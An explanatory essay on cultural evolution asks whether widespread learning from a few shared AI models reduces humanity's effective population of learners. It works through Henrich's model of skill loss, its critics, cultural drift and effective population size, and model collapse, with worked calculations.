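# Does learning through shared AI models shrink humanity's effective population of learners?

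## How skills survive by being copied, and what an AI model changes

Cultural evolution is the study of how knowledge, skills and customs change as people pass them on. Researchers use mathematical models, laboratory experiments and archaeological remains to find out why some skills improve over centuries while others vanish. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which a difficult skill survives only if enough people try to learn it. Researchers now use the term "effective population" to mean, roughly, the number of people in a group who count toward keeping its culture going. This can be far smaller than the group's total population.

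An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a program that has picked up patterns from an enormous body of text and produces new text on request. Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead, said the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion active users, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). If so many people learn from so few models, the effective population of human learners might shrink even as the actual population grows. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "effective population" means.

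### Copying a basket

People learn most of their skills from others. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Culture*, define social learning as learning that depends on observing another individual or that individual's products, and contrast it with individual learning, such as trial and error. Derex and Mesoudi (2020) use the example of basket making in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*. Someone who had never seen a basket could spend years working with willow rods and make little progress, but after a winter beside a good weaver, the same person would be able to make a usable basket.

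Social learning can also improve a skill while passing it on. A weaver finds a tighter border, a pupil copies it and adds a stronger handle, and after enough rounds the village makes baskets that none of its members could have come up with alone. In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) defines cumulative culture as this gradual build-up of innovations across individuals and generations. Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain why human repertoires differ so much from those of other animals. The term covers medicine, physics, language and social institutions as well as tools.

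The weavers don't need to know why their methods work. One may soak her rods before weaving just because her teacher did. As long as learners tend to copy whoever makes the best baskets, useful habits spread and useless ones drop out. Derex says it is still an open question how much understanding the causes helps.

Copying also introduces errors, and most of them make the skill worse. A learner may not notice that her teacher always gives a basket an odd number of upright stakes, which a single strand needs to alternate properly from one round to the next. If she then teaches others, they never see it done right. If the basket is simple, she might recover the trick by taking a finished one apart, and Derex cites experiments in which people improved simple tools over successive generations with only the finished product to learn from. But she can't recover a method this way if it leaves no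 trace in the object.

The typical learner ends up somewhat worse than the person she copied, and this shortfall is the copying loss. Learners also differ in how skilled they become, and the size of that variation is the spread. Most end up below the teacher's level, but a few end up above it through luck, an experiment, or a misunderstanding that happens to make a stronger basket. The next generation will want to copy those few, so the craft can keep improving even if the average pupil falls short of her teacher in every generation.

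Derex and Mesoudi illustrate this with two groups that learn from equally skilled teachers. In a group of twenty learners, nobody matches the teacher, so the next generation starts from a lower skill level. In a group of a hundred, several learners surpass the teacher, and the next generation starts from a higher level. People in the larger group are no more talented, but because there are more of them, it is more likely that someone does unusually well.

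Copying loss and spread are separate properties of a task. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some stylised examples. Creative writing is hard to copy and its results vary widely, while business writing is easy to copy and its results vary little. Advanced mathematics is hard to learn, but novices tend to make similar errors, so the loss is large and the spread is small.

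### What a head count leaves out

A group's census population, or head count, is a poor guide to how many chances a skill has to be passed on. Two valleys might each have five thousand people. In one, the weaving families meet at a market and look over each other's work. In the other, each hamlet keeps to itself, and the master weavers who do travel refuse to teach outsiders. Derex and Mesoudi call the lack of contact a structural barrier and the refusal to teach a behavioural one. Either barrier divides the valley into small pools of learners, each of which can lose the craft on its own.

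In simulations of several subgroups, more movement between them had much the same effect as a larger population. This effect seems to have a limit, since groups in very frequent contact grow alike and have less left to combine. Contact is also the main reason the archaeological disputes, including the one over prehistoric Tasmania, are so hard to settle. Researchers can sometimes estimate how many people lived somewhere, but seldom how many of them learned from each other.

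"Effective population" therefore has to mean something other than a head count. Writers have used it for several things at once, so it helps to keep three quantities apart.

The number of learners is the number of people who share information and try to acquire the skill. If forty people in a village of five thousand take up basket weaving, there are forty learners. If half of them decide to buy their baskets instead, there are twenty learners, even though the village's population is the same.

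The number of effective sources measures how widely learners draw on different teachers. It is the number of equally used, independent sources that would make two learners as likely to receive the same variant as they are with the actual sources. If a hundred learners are split evenly among ten master weavers, each with her own way of doing a border, there are ten effective sources. If one master has ninety-one pupils and the other nine have one each, the number drops to about 1.2, because two pupils picked at random usually have the same teacher. Ten masters who all learned their border last year from the same woman count for little more than one source, because they are not independent.

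The spread of outcomes, finally, is how much the learners differ in skill once they have finished, whoever taught them.

These quantities can change independently, so it matters which one an argument is about. In Henrich's model, every learner copies the single best weaver. Each generation therefore has one effective source, but the craft can still improve if there are enough pupils and their results vary enough. Other models assume that each learner picks a teacher at random. In those models, having few sources is itself harmful, because patterns that only a few people know die out by chance, and they die out faster when there are fewer people to copy from. A whole population learning from one source would therefore be alarming under random copying but normal in Henrich's model.

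### An AI model in the weaver's place

A master weaver can take on perhaps a dozen pupils, while a company can run one AI model for hundreds of millions of people at the same time, giving one source a wider reach than any human teacher has had. Researchers need to measure how concentrated use is and how similar the competing models are, and expectations have differed. Brinkmann and colleagues saw a rapid increase in the variety of AI models in 2023, helped by open-source software, but warned that regulation and market power could leave the world with "a small number of monolithic models."

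One model may count as more than one source, because its makers trained it on text by a vast number of people, far more than any human teacher could read. Brinkmann and colleagues expect such systems to combine knowledge from communities that never meet. A weaver in Somerset could learn a technique from Ghana without either side knowing of the other. But language models generate the sequences that are most likely given their training text, so they favour common phrases and ideas over rare ones. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that model output stays more clustered than human writing even when the operator turns up the randomness. The models also work poorly for languages and communities that have left little text. A weaver's manual skill can reach a model only if somebody has described or filmed it.

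Whether a model counts as one source or many depends on how much its answers differ between learners, however many people its training text came from. A model trained on text from ten thousand basket makers is one source if it recommends the same border to every learner who asks, and many sources if its answers vary as much as the basket makers' own designs did.

As a teacher, the model has clear advantages over a silent demonstration. Brinkmann and colleagues compare it to a book, because it stores knowledge durably, and to a human tutor, because a learner can question it. People copy more faithfully when they hear an explanation than when they only watch, so the copying loss should fall. They also mention projects that use language models to revive languages close to extinction, where the problem is a shortage of living teachers.

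Basket making is a mild case because the pupil still has to bend the willow herself, whereas an AI model can produce a finished essay or piece of software. Zhong and colleagues distinguish complement use, in which a person takes the AI's suggestions but remains the main producer of the work, from substitute use, in which the AI produces most of it. Someone who only ever uses AI as a substitute may produce excellent essays without ever learning essay writing in a way that would help the next generation.

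The makers of a model also replace it every few months, which has no close parallel among weavers. Each new version brings its corrections and mistakes to every pupil at once, and it may be trained on text that people wrote with the old version's help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) compares a shared model that stays fixed, a shared model that developers keep updating from its users' writing, and personalised models that adapt to both the individual and the population. In the last two, the models and the learners adapt to each other.

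Developers call one failure of that loop model collapse, the loss of range and quality that follows when they train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) treats it as the old problem of lossy copying on an industrial scale, with the added problem that the world changes while the copies stay the same. It takes a remedy from cultural evolution, which is to keep people in the population who learn things for themselves and to check the copies against the world. So it matters who produces the new knowledge and whether they still have a reason to. Brinkmann and colleagues were less sure that humans are indispensable here, and thought it likely that machines could find their own ways to preserve diversity.

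### Textbooks, broadcasts and search engines

Shared sources are much older than AI. Writing let people record what they would otherwise have lost, and printing spread identical copies across a continent. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) suggests that language models could matter as much to cultural evolution as early writing, markets or early governments did. Nobody can check such a large claim yet, and more modest comparisons are more useful.

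A successful textbook can reach most of the pupils in a country, which surely reduces the number of effective sources. But every reader gets the same page, and the text stays unchanged long enough for critics to find its errors. Readers also have to do the exercises themselves, and each will misunderstand them in her own way, which preserves some of the variation. Broadcasting reached more people faster and gave them even less chance to reply. A television programme on basketry can show one weaver to millions of people in an evening, but what they learn from it still depends on their own practice and the willow they use.

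The search engine is a closer precedent. Its ranking steers attention to the pages at the top, and Brinkmann and colleagues date the start of machine influence on cultural evolution to search rankings and social media feeds. But the traditional results page showed several authors, and the reader chose among them. An AI model combines its sources into one answer in which the separate authors are no longer visible. It also fits the answer to the question, which may give AI an advantage, because a model that gave a beginner in Kenya and an expert in Japan different advice would provide more variety than a textbook printed for both.

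This contrast between search engines and AI models is already fading. *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026) describes how Google's search has moved from query, results and click towards a conversation. When Google built its chatbot-style AI Mode into its main search service in 2026, more than a billion people started using it almost overnight. Many of them presumably never decided to switch from reading other people's pages to asking a model.

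### The question, and who has asked it

Brinkmann and colleagues observed that the effective size of the population that creates and maintains cultural knowledge has constrained human cultural evolution throughout history, but they left open whether intelligent machines would increase or decrease it. They cited precedents for several outcomes: digital cameras let people with little training take good photographs, visual effects created new professions in film, and farming left fewer people with a need to hunt. They also asked what level of diversity would be healthy. They worried about too much as well as too little, since models that adapt to each user's worldview could leave people without a shared view of the world. Their article is a research agenda, and they present the effects it lists as tentative conjectures.

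Zhong and colleagues used Henrich's model to ask whether AI use could cause a "cultural collapse", in which human variation and innovation shrink and cumulative culture slows. They assumed that AI reduces both the copying loss and the spread, and that substitute use reduces both more than complement use does. In their main simulation, the population that adopted substitute use was ahead at first, but the population that adopted complement use overtook it after 18 generations of learning.

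The slowdown follows from the reductions they assumed, and they acknowledge that Henrich's model lacks strong empirical validation and that theirs allows for only one general AI system. Their simulation also does not examine two of the three quantities. The number of learners never falls, because everyone keeps learning, and the AI is never a source, because people keep copying the most skilled person within reach. The simulation explores the trade-off between copying loss and spread.

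For any given skill and group of people, the worry can be split into three yes-or-no questions. Has AI use reduced the number of people who try to learn the skill and share what they learn? Do learners now draw on fewer effective sources? Do they end up with more similar abilities? The answers can differ. If a hundred thousand people took up weaving because a chatbot made it easy, and all of them learned the same border, there would be more learners but fewer effective sources. Even three yeses would not prove that the skill would decline, because better teaching reduces what is lost in copying, and a skill that people copy more accurately can survive with fewer learners.

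## Why difficult skills need many learners

Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* derives a formula for how many learners a skill needs, based on how much of the skill is lost on average when people copy it and how much learners' results vary.

### One generation of copying

Suppose every weaver in a village has a score for skill. In each generation, N learners all copy the weaver with the highest score. The typical learner scores below her by an amount called the copying loss, which Henrich writes as α (alpha). The learners' scores vary around that typical score, and β (beta) measures the spread.

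Henrich chose the Gumbel distribution for the shape of the scatter, which researchers often use for extreme events such as floods and hurricanes. It looks like a lopsided bell that drops steeply below the peak and trails off in a long tail above it, so very good results are rare but possible. Far out in the tail, each further step of one β makes a result about 2.7 times rarer. If the copying loss is 8 and the spread β is 1, the teacher's level lies eight steps above the peak, and only about one learner in 3,000 gets past it. Henrich chose this distribution because the highest values from repeated samples roughly follow a Gumbel curve, even when the samples come from the Normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve.

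The average of a Gumbel curve lies 0.577β above its peak, because the long tail pulls it up (0.577 is Euler's constant). Since the learners' peak is α below the teacher, the average learner is α − 0.577β below her.

The other distance that matters is between the average learner and the best learner. Let m be the peak of the curve. The chance that one learner scores below some level x is exp(−e^(−(x−m)/β)). The chance that all N learners score below x is that number raised to the power N, which is the same curve moved up by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best of N learners scores, on average, β ln N above the average learner.

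Each generation therefore gains β ln N by copying its best member and loses α − 0.577β in the copying:

**change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

Average skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss. Solving for N gives the critical population:

**N\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)**

N\* is the number of learners at which the best pupil, on average, just matches the teacher. With fewer learners, the best pupil in each generation tends to be less skilled than the best in the generation before.

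### A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000

With α = 8 and β = 1, N\* is exp(7.423), or about 1,670 learners. The skill's average level rises by 0.87 a generation with 4,000 learners (−8 + 0.577 + 8.294) and falls by 0.52 with 1,000 (−8 + 0.577 + 6.908). At least one learner surpasses the teacher in about three out of four generations with 4,000 learners, and in fewer than three out of ten with 1,000.

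The same fall in numbers does very different things to easier and harder skills:

| Copying loss α (spread β = 1) | Critical population N\* | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 620 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

Reducing the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000 lowers every skill's gain per generation by 1.39. The two easier skills keep improving, but more slowly, while the skill with a loss of 8 goes from slow improvement to decline. A single population can therefore get better at simple crafts while it loses difficult ones, which is the pattern Henrich wanted to explain in prehistoric Tasmania. He illustrated it with skills whose ratios of α to β were 7 and 9, and described the harder one as slowly improving at 4,000 learners. His equation gives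 a slight decline at that size, though this doesn't change the pattern.

"Difficult" here means hard to copy, and some demanding activities are fairly easy to copy. Henrich contrasts making bone-tipped arrows in Tierra del Fuego with the shellfish diving of Tasmanian women. Making an arrow took fourteen steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and a small error could ruin it. Diving in cold water took strength and a lot of practice, but he thought a learner would gain less from watching an expert do it.

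N is also much smaller than the total population. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He excluded children and assumed that men and women learned different crafts, which left 1,000 learners. Excluding older people, who seldom take up new practices, reduced this to 800. Elsewhere, N could be larger than the local group if its members often met people from other groups.

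### What the logarithm implies

The equation uses the logarithm of N, the number of learners, so the effect of a change in N depends on the proportion by which it changes. Halving N subtracts 0.69β per generation, whether the fall is from 2,000 to 1,000 or from two billion to one billion. A thousand extra learners could save a village craft but would make no noticeable difference to a skill that a billion people are learning.

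Raising a skill's difficulty, measured by the ratio of α to β, by one multiplies N\*, the number of learners needed to sustain it, by 2.7. A thousand learners can sustain a ratio of up to about 7.5, a million up to 14.4, and a billion up to 21.3. Increasing the number of learners a millionfold therefore raises the difficulty they can sustain less than threefold.

A very large population can therefore lose most of its learners of a moderately difficult skill and still improve it. If a billion people were learning the skill in the worked example, 99.999 percent of them could stop and the remaining 10,000 would still improve it. But N counts only the learners of one particular skill, and a world of eight billion people may have only a few hundred learning to build church organs.

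The spread, β, has a much stronger effect than the number of learners. In the worked example, cutting β by a tenth raises N\* from 1,670 to about 4,070, and cutting it by half raises N\* to about five million. Cutting the copying loss by a tenth lowers N\* to about 750. Much therefore depends on the assumption by Zhong and colleagues that AI reduces both the spread and the copying loss.

It also makes N\* very hard to predict for a real skill, because a modest error in either estimate can change the prediction severalfold.

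In this version of the model, skill goes up or down forever at a constant rate. Mesoudi, in the simulation tutorial *Model 9*, calls this unrealistic and suggests letting the copying loss grow as the skill becomes more advanced. If the loss is proportional to the level of skill, the population improves until the loss catches up, then stays on a plateau whose height is proportional to 0.577 + ln N. At the plateau, a population of any size has no spare learners, so any later fall in their number lowers the plateau. The effect is fairly mild because the height depends on the logarithm of N. Going from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers the plateau by about 16 percent, and going from a billion to 100 million lowers it by about 11 percent.

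### Many learners, one teacher

Since everyone in Henrich's model copies the same person, the village needs many learners, but one teacher is enough if she is the best weaver and everyone can reach her. By the other common measure, cultural effective size, this village would have a size of about one. That measure reflects how fast variants would disappear by chance under random copying.

The pupils help only if later learners can see how skilled they became. Henrich explains the threshold by imagining learners who can each look at just one person, who will be of average skill, so they lose ground every time they copy. Learners who can copy the better of two people do somewhat better, and with enough people to choose from, the gain from choosing outweighs the loss from copying. N is therefore both the number of attempts and the number of results each learner can compare. If half the village's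 weavers never showed anyone their baskets, they wouldn't count towards N, however good they were.

### Learning from parents first

Most children don't learn a craft by finding its best practitioner. Henrich allowed for this by having learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents the rest of the time. The change in average skill is then the earlier expression multiplied by p:

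**change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]**

If p is 0.2, the gain of 0.87 shrinks to 0.17 and the loss of 0.52 shrinks to 0.10. Change is slower in both directions, but N\* is still 1,670, because multiplying by p can't turn a gain into a loss.

This result generously assumes that children who learn from their parents match them on average, since the formula gives no change when p is zero. If copying a parent loses as much skill as copying a master does, children who learn only at home will almost never become the next outstanding weaver, and about 1,670 people still have to copy the best weaver. If only half the learners do that, the population threshold rises to around 3,350 learners.

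Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, modelled the two kinds of learning as two stages of life. They wanted to explain why complex tools and other signs of modern behaviour appeared at different times in different regions. In their simulation, each child first copies a parent, with Henrich's copying loss and spread. The child then picks an adult who is now more skilled than the child, with a probability proportional to how much better that adult is. The child copies this adult, again with loss, and keeps the result only if it is an improvement. The children then replace their parents, and some people move between subpopulations.

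In this simulation too, larger populations sustained more difficult skills, and more movement between subpopulations had the same effect as a larger population. The simulation's learners go to many different teachers, so population size can matter even if they don't all find the single best person.

### When learners do not look for the most skilled

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested both models by changing their assumptions. He first replaced the Gumbel curve with a Normal one, which has a thinner upper tail, so extra learners produce fewer outstanding results. Henrich's conclusion still held, but the effect was weaker. When the two curves have the same variance, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 reduces skill gain by about 0.5 a generation under the Normal curve, compared with 1.4 under the Gumbel curve. Vaesen calculated that adding a learner to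 a population of 500 under the Normal curve has the same effect as adding one to a population of about 1,290 under the Gumbel curve.

His other test weakened Powell and colleagues' result more. He kept their two stages but changed which adult the children approached in the second one. In one version, the children picked an adult at random and, as before, kept the result only if it was better than what they had learned at home. In two other versions, they favoured adults of typical skill, which represented conformity, the tendency to copy whatever is most common. Population size made almost no difference under random copying, except in very small groups, and none under conformity. Even with Powell and colleagues' own rule, 1,000 people could sustain skills only slightly more difficult than 250 people could.

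A larger population helps only if learners can compare more people as it grows, and can tell which of them are good. A child who approaches one random adult will, on average, get an average adult, whether the population is a hundred or a million. Another thousand learners may well include a brilliant one, but that doesn't help a child who chooses at random.

Henrich defended his assumption that everyone copies the best person. He wanted to explain a loss of skill, and if skill declines even when learners choose their teachers perfectly, it will surely decline when they choose badly. Vaesen accepted this for losses but pointed out that it fails for gains, which Powell and colleagues wanted to explain. I think the defence is weaker than Vaesen allowed even for losses, because it only shows that skill would decline. If learners copy at random and lose a lot of skill in copying, skill can decline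 in a population of any size, and then a fall in population isn't the cause.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues broadened the criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They added simulations in which children learn only from a parent of the same sex, and again found no link between population size and skill. They argued that parents are the main teachers in small-scale societies, and that studies of learning from other adults don't show a general habit of copying the most skilled. So they saw no empirical grounds for assuming that any ancient population learned the way Henrich's model requires.

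Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues, including Powell, Shennan and Thomas, replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They pointed out that Henrich's formula for learning from parents already covers the purely parental case, since setting p to zero gives no change whatever the population size. They treated random copying as equivalent to this case. Both sides therefore agree on the extreme case but disagree about how often people choose their teachers by skill.

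Henrich and colleagues answered that people combine conformity with other strategies. A young hunter might pick the three best hunters and do what most of them do, which filters out individual errors. The researchers cited experiments in which participants tended to copy successful people when some options gave better results than others, and to follow the majority when the aim was to match everyone else. Making a good tool is much more like the first situation. This seems a convincing answer to simulations in which learners only conform.

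They also reviewed field studies and found the same two stages in most of them. Aka foragers in central Africa said they had learned most skills from their parents, but boys and young men also learned from great elephant hunters. In the Congo Basin, the anthropologist Robert Aunger compared people's food taboos with their parents' and found that people had changed their own taboos after about age 20, even though people tend to name a parent when asked who taught them. Fijian villagers turned to people other than their parents mostly for skills in which some people were much better than others.

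This evidence makes purely parental learning implausible as a general rule. It is weaker evidence against Vaesen's random-copying simulation, because the simulated children also learned in two stages. Population size matters only if learners choose their later teachers by skill. The Fijian and Aka cases suggest that they do, but Henrich and colleagues concede that some of the other studies can't distinguish between choosing by success, prestige or age. On balance, the evidence favours some selective copying, perhaps a good deal for skills where differences are easy to see, but much less than the model's perfect choice.

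Henrich and colleagues also argued that many later models make different assumptions and still find an effect of population size. In Kobayashi and Aoki's model, the number of people each learner can observe and the total population both matter, and the effect in large populations is stronger than in Henrich's original model. In a model by Lehmann and colleagues, larger populations keep more separate traits even when people copy at random or only from their parents, because small populations lose traits by chance. This is an effect of population size on how many traits a population has, not on how well people perform a difficult one.

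The choice of curve also has some empirical support. Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga learning a new weaving technique, and their skill followed a Gumbel curve. He used the results to estimate α and β, and Henrich and colleagues report that losses looked quite plausible if the instructors weren't skilled enough. The study covers one craft in one place, but estimates like these are the most useful evidence for the model.

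### Practice, specialists and worse nets

Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the inference that declining skill leads to lost technology. Suppose a group catches 100 fish a day with nets, then loses some members to disease, and its nets get worse until it catches only 90. It might switch to simple hand lines, as Henrich's account implies, but it could also store more food, trade with its neighbours, or keep using the worse nets because it has fewer people to feed.

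Henrich and colleagues replied that many tools don't get worse so gradually. People who forget how to make bowstrings are left with useless bows, not bows that are 10 percent less effective, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless too. This is a good answer for tools whose parts depend on one another, but it goes beyond the equation, in which skill changes smoothly. The critics' point still holds for a skill like net making.

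The critics also complained that Henrich equates "complexity" with difficulty of copying, when others define it by the number of parts or how the parts depend on one another. His co-authors answered that the model is about skill and doesn't use the word. Their answer seems right, and the complaint matters more for people who test the model by counting tools.

The objection about practice time is harder to dismiss, and the reply doesn't answer it directly. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people get better at a skill by practising, so a shrinking population could make up for its missing talent by spending more time learning. In the equation, more practice would reduce the copying loss, α. With 1,000 learners left, the skill in the worked example would hold steady if α fell from 8 to about 7.5, or roughly 6 percent, which a few more hours of practice might well achieve. With only 100 learners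 left, α would have to fall by about 35 percent. Practice could therefore rescue a skill just below its threshold, but probably not one far below it. Extra practice also takes time away from other skills, and it can't reliably bring back a trick that nobody remembers.

Specialisation raises the same issue. If a village leaves its pottery to a few potters, it has fewer learners, but each practises far more, and Vaesen and colleagues note that the pottery may well get better. Henrich and colleagues agree that specialisation matters, though they see it as partly a result of accumulating knowledge, since nobody can learn everything. They describe how, in the Levant of the fifth and third millennia BCE, a handful of potters used a wheel technique to make vessels for the elite. The technique was more efficient than shaping pots by hand, but when upheavals brought down the elite, it disappeared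 along with the potters. It lasted only later, once many more potters were using it. Very few learners had apparently been enough to keep up the skill, so it was lost through an accident to a small group, a risk that Henrich's equation leaves out.

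## Counting sources when many people learn from a few

The wheel technique in the Levant disappeared along with the few potters who used it. A technique can also disappear without upheaval, just because nobody happens to copy it. How quickly that happens depends on how many people the learners copy in total and how evenly the learners are spread among those people. Henrich's equation doesn't measure either of these.

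### Losing a border by chance

Suppose ten weavers each make baskets with a different border, and ten pupils each copy a weaver picked at random. Some weavers will get two or three pupils and others none, so on average three or four of the ten borders vanish in the first generation. If each generation copies the last this way, the losses continue until only one border remains, which may be no better than the rest. Researchers call this drift, a term from genetics, where rare versions of a gene vanish from small populations by chance.

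Drift is weaker in larger groups. If one weaver in ten uses a particular border, its chance of vanishing in a generation is 35 percent in a group of ten weavers and practically zero in a group of a thousand.

Geneticists study drift with an idealised Wright-Fisher population. Its size, N, stays constant, and each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the last one. Geneticists usually measure variety as the chance that two randomly picked members have different variants. On average, that chance falls by a fraction 1/N each generation, so a group of 1,000 takes about 700 generations to lose half its variety, and a group of 20 takes about 14.

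Real groups rarely work like this. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, define a group's cultural effective size, N_e, as the size of the Wright-Fisher population that would drift at the same rate. In their example, a group of 1,000 that shrank to ten people ten generations ago and then recovered has an N_e of only about 92, because the one tiny generation weighs heavily in the average. With one learner in ten inventing a new variant, they expect this group to have about 41 variants, compared with 223 in a group that has always had 500 people. They add that culture may recover from such a collapse much faster than genes do.

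For a group of constant size, their formula is:

**N_e = (N − 1) / σ²**

Here σ² is the variance in how many learners copy each person. Under random copying, the variance is almost exactly 1, so N_e equals N. The more unevenly learners are spread across sources, the larger the variance and the smaller N_e. N_e is also the inverse of the chance that two learners copied the same person. In a group of constant size where every source has its own variant, N_e therefore equals the number of effective sources.

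Suppose that only R people teach, and learners choose among them at random. The variance becomes (N − 1)/R, and the formula reduces to N_e = R. If ten weavers teach a village of 1,000, N_e is 10, and it would still be 10 if they taught a city of a million. If everyone learns from one weaver, N_e is 1.

Earlier writers, including Henrich and his co-authors in 2016, described the effective population as the number of people who share information. Deffner and colleagues object that this is closer to what geneticists call the breeding population. A thousand people can share information freely and still have an effective population size (N_e) of ten.

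### Conformity, contact and networks

Deffner and colleagues simulated groups of 1,000 to see what else changes N_e, starting with conformity, in which learners copy common variants more often than their frequency alone would predict. When learners became strongly conformist, N_e dropped at once because most of them copied the users of a few common variants. It recovered to about 1,000 once nearly everyone had the same variant, since it no longer mattered whom they copied. When learners favoured rare variants instead, the group ended up with more variety but a lower N_e than under random copying.

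N_e therefore measures how fast chance removes variety, and a group can have a high N_e even with almost no variety left. A single estimate of N_e for people who use AI would be of little use for judging how alike they already are.

When people moved permanently between two groups of constant size, N_e stayed the same at every rate of movement. Variety rose sharply with even a little movement, because migrants brought new variants, and then levelled off. When people only visited and served as extra teachers, N_e rose under the definition based on the chance that two learners share a teacher, because that chance fell. It didn't rise under another common definition, which is based on how much the frequencies of variants fluctuate between generations. Deffner and colleagues conclude that contact matters for culture, but probably not because it raises N_e.

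Finally, they restricted learners to copying their neighbours in a social network. When contacts formed at random, N_e equalled the head count, however many contacts people had. In networks where a few people had a huge number of contacts, N_e was much lower. In networks of tight local clusters, it was higher than the head count, because no one had very many pupils and a rare variant could survive within its own cluster. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is an extreme case of a highly connected teacher, while a craft learned from neighbours is closer to the clustered networks.

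The same population can have a different N_e for each of its skills. Premo and Tostevin (2016), in *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape*, simulated 25 groups of foragers who could observe one toolmaking trait only at each other's home bases and another at both home bases and hunting camps. The trait they could observe in fewer places kept more variety. In the standard theory that Premo and Tostevin use, the variety a group settles at is proportional to N_e multiplied by the rate at which learners introduce new variants. A tenfold fall in N_e therefore does no lasting harm to variety if learners also introduce new variants ten times as often.

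Deffner and colleagues know of no method for estimating N_e in a complex cultural system, so any figure for AI users has to come from simplifying assumptions.

### Five models and eight billion people

This calculation is an original illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that a share q of the world's N people learn a skill from AI, split evenly among M models, while everyone else copies a randomly chosen person. Each model teaches one variant of the skill, different from the others'.

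Pick two learners at random. The chance that both use AI is q², and if they do, the chance that they use the same model is 1/M. The chance that both copy people is (1 − q)², and if they do, the chance that they copy the same person is 1/N. If one uses AI and the other copies a person, they have different sources. Adding up the ways to share a source gives:

**1/N_e = q²/M + (1 − q)²/N**

With eight billion people and five models, N_e is about 50,000 if 1 percent of people learn from AI, 500 if 10 percent do, and 20 if half do. The billions who still copy each other hardly affect these numbers, because the chance that two of them copy the same person is so small. N_e is roughly M/q², where M is the number of models and q is the share of people who learn from AI, so doubling M doubles N_e and halving q quadruples it. As few as 200,000 AI learners would cut N_e from eight billion to four billion.

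Unequal popularity lowers the effective number of sources further. If one of the five models has 60 percent of the users and the others have 10 percent each, the five count as only 2.5 equally popular models.

Even with an N_e of 500 in a population of eight billion, drift would take about 350 generations of learning to halve the variety. This assumes that each new version of a model takes its variant from a random person. If the models keep teaching the same variants, people's own variants would lose half their users in about seven generations, because a tenth of learners in each generation take up a model's variant instead. This loss comes mainly from learners repeatedly copying an unchanging source, which N_e doesn't capture.

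### When one model teaches many variants

The calculation's weakest assumption is that a model teaches one variant. A chatbot can describe thousands of borders, while a weaver may know only one. Suppose each model passes on K distinct variants, all equally likely, and no two models share any. Two users of the same model then receive the same variant with probability 1/K, so the AI term becomes q²/(MK).

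| Share learning from AI (q) | N_e if each model teaches one variant | N_e if each model teaches 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 50 million |
| 10% | 500 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 20,000 |

If a model reproduced the full variety of humans, learning from it would be like copying a random person, and the effective population, N_e, would stay at eight billion no matter how many people used the model. N_e therefore depends at least as much on K as on how many people use AI.

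K, like the number of sources, has to be an effective number. Suppose a model can describe 1,000 borders but recommends one of them to half of the people who ask, and the other 999 equally often to the rest. The chance that two users get the same border is about one in four, so the model's effective K is only about four. If half the world learned from five such models, N_e would be about 80, rather than the 20,000 that K = 1,000 would give. Because language models tend to produce common phrases and ideas, their effective K is probably well below the number of variants they can describe.

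K can also shrink over time through model collapse. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that in a simple mathematical version of this process, the models lose variety exactly as a Wright-Fisher population does. Each new model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output, which may miss rare items by chance. The size of that sample plays the role of population size, so a larger sample slows the loss.

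Adding fresh real-world data to each sample eventually stops the decline in variety. The level at which it stops depends mainly on the number of real examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. With one real example per generation, successive models keep about two thirds of the original variety, and with ten they keep 95 percent, however much model output the real examples are mixed with.

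This is less reassuring than it sounds, because common items account for most of the variety on this measure. Even with ten thousand real examples per generation, a border that occurs in one real example in ten thousand has only about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once. The examples also have to be about the right subject, so preserving rare basket borders would take many real baskets. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and found that the models kept about half of a topic's rare items when all the real data covered that topic, but only 7 percent when the same amount of data was spread across all ten.

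Real neural networks only roughly follow the simple version. In Gilestro's tests, networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, because they gave some probability to items that weren't in their training data. An image generator lost it faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations of training on its own output. When about 10 percent of its training data was real, it kept all thirty. These networks were small, and the results don't show how much variety a commercial chatbot has lost.

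The calculation also assumes that learners copy whatever the model gives them. In the mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, writers instead settle on a mixture of the AI's style and the style they prefer. Even if the AI has only one style, writers who give their own preferences some weight still differ from one another, though the differences shrink as the pressure to conform increases. Variety disappears completely if they all give their own preferences no weight. Retraining the AI on the writers' text changes the style that everyone moves towards, but if all the writers conform equally, the differences between them stay the same. How much weight real users give their own preferences has to be measured.

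### Low N_e, rising skill

In Henrich's village N_e is 1, the lowest it can be, yet skill can still rise if there are enough learners.

The difference between the number of learners and N_e is easy to miss because "effective population size" can refer to either. The tutorial *Model 9*, for example, uses the term for the number of learners in Henrich's model, which can be in the thousands when N_e is 1.

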